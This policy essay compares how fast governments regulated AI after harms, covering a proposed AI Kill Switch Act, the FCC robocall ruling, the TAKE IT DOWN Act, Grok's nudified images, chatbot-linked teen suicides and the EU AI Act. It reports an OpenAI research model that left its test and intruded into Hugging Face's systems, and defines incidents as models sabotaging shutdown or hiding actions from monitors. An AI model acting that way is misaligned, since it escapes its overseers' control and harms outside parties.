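The AI Kill Switch Act (2026) would make large developers keep the ability to cut off users, suspend a system or shut it down. A developer would have 15 days to tell the Department of Homeland Security about a "covered incident". Once the department determined that one had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask it to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for those of the emergency provisions.

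An incident counts, even if it causes no damage, when a system sabotages a shutdown instruction, conceals what it is doing from a monitor or pursues a goal that its developer didn't intend. The definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, so it may not count, although it otherwise seems to fit the definition well.

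A government lawyer could reply that the test effectively ended once the models left OpenAI's network, and the bill does describe red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing daily fines in the millions would fight hard over what the phrase means.

Excluding tests makes sense because safety researchers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and companies might test less if every success counted as an incident. The drafters could limit the exclusion to behavior that stays inside the test, which would still protect this research but cover the Hugging Face breach. When a model gets into an outsider's computers, the outsider has the same problem whether or not it happened during a test.

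The bill also applies only to developers that offer the technology to others. OpenAI reported that an internal research model was the main driver of the intrusion, and the company says it never intended to release that model. It did release the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers, but the bill's revenue test may exclude it. A developer must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a single model, one launched in 2026 would have no 2025 revenue, and the law would not cover it in its first months, when it is least familiar. If the phrase means all of a company's large models together, this problem does not arise. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, so it could clarify the phrase and perhaps extend the law to unreleased models.

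Even with full coverage, the shutdown requirement would probably not have prevented this breach, because OpenAI could already stop the test and its staff decided on June 27 not to. The reporting duty might have helped more. If it had covered tests, and if the June 27 alarm had counted as an incident, a report would have been due by July 12, just before the week Hugging Face detected the intrusion. An official would still have had to read the report and notice what OpenAI's staff had missed.

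The bill would exempt nonpublic information in those reports from freedom-of-information requests. Companies will probably be more candid as a result, and publishing details of a security hole can help attackers. But NASA removes the names from its aviation reports and publishes many of them, so that everyone can learn from one crew's mistake. The bill doesn't require similar publication, and a confidential report to one department wouldn't spread the lessons that way. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy center at Georgetown University, urging OpenAI to share more "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it".

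### A bill in days, a law much later

A single House member can introduce a bill on any day the House is in session. Making it law normally requires committee approval, a majority in both chambers, often 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. An incident encourages members to introduce bills, since the sponsor gets publicity whether or not the bill passes, but it does much less to get those bills through the later steps. The number of bills introduced after an incident is therefore a poor measure of whether a legislature is catching up with AI releases.

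On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, a procedure that skips the usual steps but fails if a single senator objects. His bill was milder than the House bill because companies, not the government, would control the kill switch. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. Even if each of the other 99 senators had only a 2% chance of objecting, independently of the rest, such a request would succeed only about one time in seven.

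*Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Paul wanted a better understanding of AI regulation before the bill went ahead. This is the evidence dilemma again, and his request was not unreasonable two months after a breach. His objection would be stronger if the Senate had been using the time to gather evidence.

At the hearing on September 30, Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their AI agents do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that existing civil law may already cover some of that damage, but that criminal laws are awkward to apply because they usually require proof of a human's intent. He suggested strict liability, which means having to pay even without proof of carelessness, when an agent injures someone or damages critical infrastructure.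 Other senators worried that limits on American companies would help China.

By then there were too many proposed solutions. Besides the two kill-switch bills and Hawley's liability plan, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning "superintelligent" AI, and the bill from Trahan and Obernolte had run into a dispute over whether federal rules should override stronger state ones. Kingdon's theory treats a ready proposal as an advantage, but several rival proposals can use up the time a window allows. On September 16, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the November elections as "essentially shut". Two weeks later, the same reporters found that talks on a joint Senate bill had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and a Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner.

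People who could use existing law moved sooner or needed less agreement than lawmakers drafting new statutes. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. On September 29, a nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking a court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Neither action sets a general standard for testing dangerous models.

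At the end of November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and new members arriving in January. Otherwise the bill will expire with the old Congress and he will have to reintroduce it. Even if the president signed it on December 31 and Homeland Security met its 90-day deadline, the shutdown and reporting rules would not exist until about the end of March 2027, more than eight months after the breach became public. By METR's faster estimate of the doubling time, time horizons would have grown about fivefold over those months.

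The bill's prospects may depend more on the election than on the breach. In November, House Democrats, who will control the House from January, chose Lieu as caucus chairman, their fourth-ranking post. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, so he will probably have another proposal ready when the next incident happens.

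## AI laws passed after harm: four cases with their delays

The AI Kill Switch Act may expire in committee, but other AI scandals have led to binding rules. One rule took effect 18 days after the incident people associate with it, while another didn't impose its main duty for more than two and a half years. Part of the difference depends on which day the count starts.

### A cloned voice in New Hampshire

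On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The New Hampshire Department of Justice announced an investigation the next day in *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) and told voters to ignore the message. It had traced the calls by February 6. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, counted 9,581 calls in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024).

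On February 8 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law forbids most artificial or prerecorded voice calls to homes unless the recipient has agreed beforehand. The ruling took effect on release, 18 days after the robocall.

The FCC, however, had done most of the legal work before the robocall, though the call may have sped up its ruling. According to that ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC opened an inquiry in November 2023 and said that cloned voices appeared to fall under the old law. On January 16, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general asked it to confirm this. No commenters objected.

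Robocalls with AI voices remain legal within the restrictions that already applied to recorded ones, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The headline of the FCC's news release, which said the agency was making AI voices in robocalls illegal, therefore overstated the ruling. The ruling also added little against Kramer. His message was a recording, so the 1991 law's restrictions on "prerecorded" voices already covered it, however he had made the voice. The ruling matters more for software that holds a live conversation with whoever picks up.

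Enforcement has gone badly. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under a law against showing somebody else's number on the caller ID. It didn't accuse him of breaking the robocall law, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024). Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million. State prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in the primary and that the message never named Biden, Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

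The robocall law finally had an effect in a civil suit, when a federal judge ordered Kramer in November 2025 to pay $7,500 to each of three voters. According to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), each award consists of $500 under the robocall law and $2,000 under state election law, both tripled because Kramer acted knowingly. The robocall law accounts for $1,500 per voter, or $4,500 in total. Kramer told reporters that he would pay neither the damages nor the fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

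He also testified that he had made the calls to warn people about AI and the lack of rules for it. If that was true, he deliberately created a focusing event, but the FCC found that he had meant to deceive voters.

### Sexual deepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

People have used AI to put women's faces into pornography since at least 2017. This took some skill at first, but almost none by October 2023. That month, girls at high schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, learned that classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew about 45 million views in roughly 17 hours before the company removed it.

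Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House didn't take it up before the session ended, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it in January 2025. The House then passed it by 409 votes to 2. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) dates that vote to April 28 and President Trump's signature to May 19.

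The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". The penalty is up to two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The criminal ban applied immediately, but platforms had a year to set up a way for people to request removal. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The criminal ban took effect about 19 months after the school cases, and the platform duty about 31 months after them.

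The Act covers only fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real picture. It fits the school cases well, and the fit has improved as image generators have become more realistic. But 48 hours is a long time for an image to stay online. The Swift post came down well within that limit, so the deadline wouldn't have sped up its removal.

Another gap is that the crime consists of publishing. A boy who makes a fake picture of a classmate and keeps it on his phone doesn't commit it, and neither does a company whose software makes the picture for him. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the platform duty, has tried to act against such companies anyway. In May 2026 it sent warning letters to 12 websites offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, according to Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*.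 In the letters, the FTC complains that the sites have no removal process, but adds that this isn't a formal finding of a violation. A site that displays the pictures to the public probably needs such a process, but it is much less clear whether a site needs one if it sends each picture only to the customer.

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty on April 7, 2026. He had more than 100 AI models on his phone and used them to harass several victims, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years (404 Media, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Washington Times (2026) lists three counts, one of them under the Act, and that count carried at most three years. At least 12 of the 15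 years must therefore come from older laws against cyberstalking and obscene images of children.

The public record of enforcement against platforms is thinner. NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the law, celebrated the first seizures of website domains in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026). The FTC opened a complaints site in May and was still explaining how to use it in September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Investigations take time, so four months of letters and complaints isn't strong evidence that enforcement is failing.

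### Removing too much

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the platform duty because they expect companies to delete lawful material. The incentives do favor deletion. A platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is generally safe from lawsuits. If a moderator thinks there is only a 1% chance that a request is justified, leaving the image up has an expected cost of about $530, and taking it down costs almost nothing.

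This exaggerates the pressure somewhat, because the FTC has to notice the case and show that the platform failed to comply "reasonably". Still, few moderators will spend an hour investigating when they can delete the image without penalty. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to contest its removal, and it sets no penalty for a false request. American copyright law includes both safeguards, and Congress could have copied them.

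The Act's most serious free-speech problem is that its criminal provision excludes images that are a matter of public concern, but its removal duty does not. If a politician sends an indecent photograph of himself to a stranger, a newspaper may be free to publish it, but a platform that hosts the picture could still have to remove it within 48 hours of his request. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law for himself, which critics took as a sign of how powerful people might use it.

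Supporters can reply that most people requesting removal will be telling the truth, and that a slow appeal process would defeat the purpose for them. That is a good reason to remove first and hear objections afterward, but not to leave out an objection process altogether.

### Grok and the ban on nudifiers

Around New Year 2026, users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photos on request. A user could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to show her in a transparent bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

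The TAKE IT DOWN Act was already law, but its requirements for platforms would not take effect for more than four months. Even if they had been in effect, they would not have covered many of these pictures, because the Act defines an intimate image as one showing nudity or sexual conduct, and a picture of someone in a bikini generally shows neither.

Britain responded faster because Parliament had already passed two relevant laws. On January 12 Ofcom, the media regulator, opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act of 2023. In June 2025 Parliament had also made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, even if the image is never published. The offense needed no further drafting or votes, but ministers didn't bring it into force for more than half a year. The scandal prompted them to do so within about five weeks.

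The European Commission opened its own proceedings against X on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. European legislators then targeted the tools themselves by adding a ban on nudifiers to a bill to simplify the AI Act, which was already moving through the European Parliament. In June the Parliament approved the bill by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The ban also covers the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. It reportedly applies from December 2026, so there is no enforcement record yet.

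Five and a half months from scandal to vote is quick for the EU. The process was this fast largely because lawmakers added the ban on nudifiers to an existing bill, whereas a separate proposal would have had to begin with a Commission draft. But members who disliked the rest of the bill had to accept or reject the whole package, so the 174 abstentions aren't evidence of doubts about the ban.

The ban fits the problem better than a removal rule because it applies before an image is made. It will be easy to apply to an app that advertises undressing people. Applying it to a general image generator will be harder, because a determined user may get the generator to produce a nude that its developer tried to block, and regulators will have to decide how much prevention is enough. The ban will also do little to stop someone who runs an open-weight image model at home.

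### Deaths of young chatbot users

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His death became widely known only that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had died at 16, sued OpenAI over his use of ChatGPT. According to the law firm ZwillGen, such suits claim that chatbots facilitated suicide, fostered dependency or put engagement ahead of safety.

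California's SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", roughly those that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*, a state senator introduced the bill on January 30, 2025, the governor signed it on October 13, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law therefore took effect about 22 months after Setzer's death and 14 months after his mother's lawsuit. The difference matters because legislators can't respond to a death they haven't heard of, and in the eight months before the lawsuit, hardly anyone outside the family and the company could have known there was anything to respond to.

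Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. For minors, they must add break reminders and measures against sexual content. Starting in July 2027, they must also send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. An injured user can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

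These are mostly process rules, which is appropriate because the evidence is uncertain. The chatbot lawsuits rested on allegations, and a suicide seldom has one cause. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families in January 2026, so those cases won't produce a verdict on what the chatbot contributed. Requiring companies to publish a suicide-prevention procedure and report on its use makes sense even if the chatbots turn out to be a minor factor, though it would make more sense if the reports started sooner.

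The safeguards for children are the weak point. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) explains that they apply when the operator knows the user is a minor. A company that doesn't ask users their age therefore has fewer obligations. Requiring proof of age would close that gap, but adults would then have to show identification to talk to a chatbot about something like their depression, and some wouldn't.

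New York had passed a similar law with fewer requirements earlier in 2025, and Washington and Oregon followed in 2026. In Congress, Senator Hawley's GUARD Act would go much further by barring companies from offering AI companions to minors.

Ordinary liability law may have moved the industry before any of these statutes did. Garcia sued for negligence and a defective product, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed. The judge wasn't prepared to accept Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, at least at that early stage. In November 2025, the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. SB 243 doesn't require that and hadn't yet taken effect. The prospect of a jury trial gave Character.AI an obvious reason to change its product, though the pending statute and bad publicity may also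 have contributed.

### ChatGPT in Italy and China

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and two very different governments took binding action within nine months. The launch itself is hard to call a "harm", but Italy could point to an incident. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that ChatGPT leaked some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details on March 20, 2023.

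Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted alone under an urgent procedure and ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The rest of the board ratified the order on April 8, according to the authority's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The order was based on the EU's general data protection law, which had applied since 2018. Among other things, the Garante objected that OpenAI did not properly tell people how it used their data and did not check users' ages, although OpenAI said the service was for people aged 13 and over.

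OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. On April 11 the Garante listed what the company had to change by the end of the month, and OpenAI restored access on April 28 with modest changes. It published clearer information, gave people a way to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, found that the output of Italian software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half over the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Meanwhile, more Italians began using tools that get around blocks. Such a short disruption seems tolerable, but the quick recovery also suggests that people can evade a national block on an online service within days.

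In Italy, as with the US order against Fable 5, an official used an old power to take a new model off the market for a few weeks. But the Garante published its reasons and conditions, and a board had to approve the order within days, which is closer to the transparent process Anthropic asked for in 2026. The Garante didn't finish its investigation until 19 months after the block, when it fined OpenAI €15 million in its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

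China's government acted before its public had much access to the technology. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT there, and Chinese companies were still preparing rivals. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on April 11, 2023, the same day as the Garante's list. It issued the final version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), on July 10, and the rules took effect on August 15. Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* calls the measures the country's first binding regulation on generative AI.

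Besides completing the security assessment and filing, companies must label generated images and video, use lawful training data, handle complaints and exclude content the state forbids. The measures had the best timing of the rules in this group because they took effect before wide release. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public about two weeks later, on August 31. The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024.

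China managed this partly by making companies wait. The measures focus on content, so they are poorly suited to dealing with a model that can break into computers. They also require output to uphold "core socialist values", so a chatbot that answers honestly about the Tiananmen massacre would break the rules. American and European governments couldn't and shouldn't copy the content rules.

### Why some rules came so much sooner

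| Trigger and rule | First official action | Rule adopted | Duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall, January 21, 2024: FCC ruling | 1 day | 18 days | 18 days |
| Grok images, about January 1, 2026: UK offense of creating deepfakes | 11 days | Before the scandal | About 5 weeks |
| ChatGPT launch, November 30, 2022: Italy's order | 4 months (10 days after the leak) | 4 months | 4 months |
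| ChatGPT launch: China's interim measures | 4 months | 7 months | 8½ months |
| Grok images: EU nudifier ban | Under 4 weeks | 5½ months | Reportedly 11 months |
| Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024: California's SB 243 | 11 months | 19½ months | 22 months (reports: 40) |
| School deepfakes, October 2023: TAKE IT DOWN Act | 8 months | 19 months | 19 months (platforms: 31) |

The delays depended most on whether a regulator already had the legal power to act. The FCC, Ofcom and the Garante could all act within days of an incident because legislators had passed broad laws years earlier. The two new American statutes each took about 19 months to pass.

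Opposition alone can't explain that delay, since both statutes passed almost unanimously. SB 243 cleared California's Assembly by 59 votes to 1 and its Senate by 33 to 3, according to GovBuddy. Most AI bills fail, and these passed because opposition was weak, but legislators still needed time to learn of the problem, draft a bill and take it through committees. In California, 11 months passed between Setzer's death and the bill's introduction, longer than the eight and a half months between its introduction and the governor's signature. Congress lost nearly five months when the House let the Senate's first version lapse.

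Visible victims seem to affect whether a law passes more than how fast it passes. Teenagers and grieving parents testified for the two slowest rules in the table. The quickest rule followed a fake robocall, and the three named plaintiffs who sued over it had all recognized the fake and voted anyway. China acted without any particular victim.

Centralized authority also helps. China went from a published draft to a rule in force in 126 days, while California took 336 days from a bill to duties in force, and Congress took 23 months from a bill to duties for platforms. But the Garante, which operates in a democracy, was faster than Beijing because one official could act alone for a few days within a narrow mandate. Apparently, a government can act quickly by centralizing power over one type of decision without centralizing everything else. The draft met resistance even in China, where the final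 measures dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a faulty model and added the exemption for nonpublic services.

These comparisons call for caution because seven rules are a small sample, and the table includes only harms that eventually led to action. We would need to add the many harms that led to none to tell how strongly victims or legal powers affect the odds of action. The starting dates are also debatable. If we count from 2017, when sexual deepfakes first spread online, the platform duty took more than eight years.

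### Fast rules and narrow ones

Regulators who used existing powers acted quickly, but they could address only the part of the problem that the old law covered. The FCC's ruling doesn't apply if someone posts the fake Biden recording on social media instead of phoning voters. Italy's order dealt with personal data, which was only one of the concerns about ChatGPT. The new statutes fit the harms that prompted them much better, but they leave out similar harms. For example, a fake video of a teacher shouting racist abuse can end a career, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't cover it because the Act applies only to intimate images.

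Free-speech law largely explains this narrowness in the United States. California passed broader laws in 2024 against deceptive deepfakes of election candidates, and a federal judge struck down two of them in August 2025, one on First Amendment grounds. The robocall law is easier to defend in court because it regulates how a caller reaches people, whatever the message. Legislators who want a rule to survive in court therefore have good reason to keep it narrow, even though they will need another for the next kind of fake.

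On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Few developers could have ruled out such harms for any model. Newsom said the bill might amount to a ban on minors using these tools. He was probably right, though some of the bill's supporters would have accepted a ban.

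## Laws written before the harm: the EU AI Act and US state laws on frontier models

Two weeks before that veto, Newsom signed a law about disasters that no AI model has yet caused, such as helping someone release a biological weapon. New York and Illinois have since passed close copies of it, and the European Union adopted a much broader law in 2024. All four are anticipatory laws, because legislators wrote them before the worst of the harms they cover. Legislators acted without waiting for deaths, but the drafters had to guess what the technology would look like by the time the duties began.

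### A law about uses

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applications, grading exams and deciding who gets a loan. It left most other uses alone. This design was reasonable when a company bought one system to do one job, but one customer may use a general-purpose model to screen job applications and another to write poems, and the developer may not know how each customer uses it.

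On December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted a negotiating position on the AI Act that already dealt with general-purpose systems. Officials must have done most of the drafting before they saw ChatGPT. Most accounts credit ChatGPT with forcing a rewrite of the Act, and they are mostly right, because it made the question urgent. Negotiators then added separate duties for the models themselves, although CSIS reports that national governments in particular were reluctant to impose them.

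The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties start in stages, and the EU changed some of the dates in 2026.

| Part of the Act | Start date set in 2024 | Start date now | Months after the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | 51 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged | 63 |
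| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 87 |

The high-risk duties were the core of the 2021 proposal, but they will start last. Negotiators agreed on the duties for models only in December 2023, and those duties began about 20 months later.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act's strictest duties for AI models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

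Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate this number. Training takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters (the weights) that the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces, called tokens, in the training data. By Meta's own figures, the largest version of its open-weight model Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024. That gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one of 10^26.

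DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and a rule based only on that threshold would not have covered R1, even though it came close to the best American models on many tests in January 2025.

The Act provides ways to correct such mistakes. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model isn't capable enough to be classified this way. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament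 or the Council objects.

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations will probably need to be updated. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grows four or five times a year. At that rate, a fixed threshold falls behind those models by a factor of ten in about a year and a half. When negotiators settled on 10^25, only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models were above it, by outside estimates. By May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch listed about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 and three above 10^26. The European rule therefore covered about six times as many of the listed models as a rule set at 10^26 would have.

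Raising the threshold would spare developers whose models are no longer near the frontier, but it would also let more efficient models like R1 fall below it. That makes the power to designate individual models more important, but officials must notice a model in time to use it. The scientific panel could not have warned them during the first ten months that the model duties applied, because the EU didn't appoint it until June 2026.

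### What Europe requires before a release

The Act contains little detail on how developers of models above the threshold should test them, reduce their risks and keep them secure. Legislators left that to the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies, academics and campaign groups.

The code was due by May 2, 2025, but the Commission published it on July 10, about three weeks before the duties began. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign has to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

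Under the code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health or property. CSIS quotes Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the code, saying that companies should not "grade their own homework". The code requires a signatory to bring in outside evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the signatory can't find qualified experts. The second exception may be hard to avoid because so few people can do the work, but it also gives companies a reason not to search hard.

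Under the EU AI Act, a developer can release a model without an official's approval. The developer runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the European Commission disagrees, it can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

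For the first year, however, the Commission had none of these powers, so companies had duties that nobody could enforce. By early December 2026 it had held them for four months. That is too short to judge enforcement by the number of fines, since the Commission took almost two years to fine X in its first case under the Digital Services Act. But if a case against an AI developer takes as long, the developer will probably have replaced the model several times before the decision. The power to order changes to a model then matters more than the fine, and using it requires staff who can act quickly. The Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people for the 18 or so models above the threshold on Epoch's list, or roughly two per model, and they also have to handle the code, the incident reports and other work.

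### The 2026 postponement

In November 2025, nine months before the main high-risk duties were due to start, the Commission proposed delaying them, partly because Europe's standards bodies hadn't finished writing the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to comply. The European Parliament approved the package, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026. It gave stand-alone systems such as CV sorters another 16 months and AI built into products another 12.

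Postponing the duties was better than enforcing them before companies had an agreed way to meet them, but it didn't make them easier to understand or cheaper to fulfill. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU should have fixed this instead of delaying. People who think the Act demands too little complain instead that if a CV sorter unfairly rejects somebody in early 2027, the duties the Commission designed for exactly this case six years earlier still won't apply. The applicant will have to rely on data protection and discrimination law, which the Commission itself considers insufficient for the problems AI brings.

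For frontier models, the postponement changed much less. Their duties had already started, and the EU left the date for enforcing them alone.

### California's first attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which went further than Europe had. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general, be able to switch off models under their control, and face liability if those models caused harm. CSIS adds that the bill would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

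Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. DeepSeek released R1 less than four months later, which made this look like a good prediction, at least about capability.

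But exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 therefore concentrates on big developers even more than SB 1047 did, so the objection to size can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The more obvious difference is that SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for harm. Newsom could fairly reply that a law promising less protection is also less likely to give a false sense of security.

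*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, recommended greater transparency, whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations. The legislature adopted the first two in SB 53. CSIS found that lawmakers added mandatory third-party evaluations to the bill in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote.

### What the three state laws require

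The table is based on the text of the statutes, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
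| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
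| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025, amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

In each state, a large developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it would respond to an incident. It must follow that framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them.

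The laws cover some of the period before release, when staff already use a model that the public hasn't seen. A large developer has to assess the risks of this internal use and send the state summaries, normally every three months. The threshold counts later training as well as the original run, so a developer can't stay below it by splitting the work into stages.

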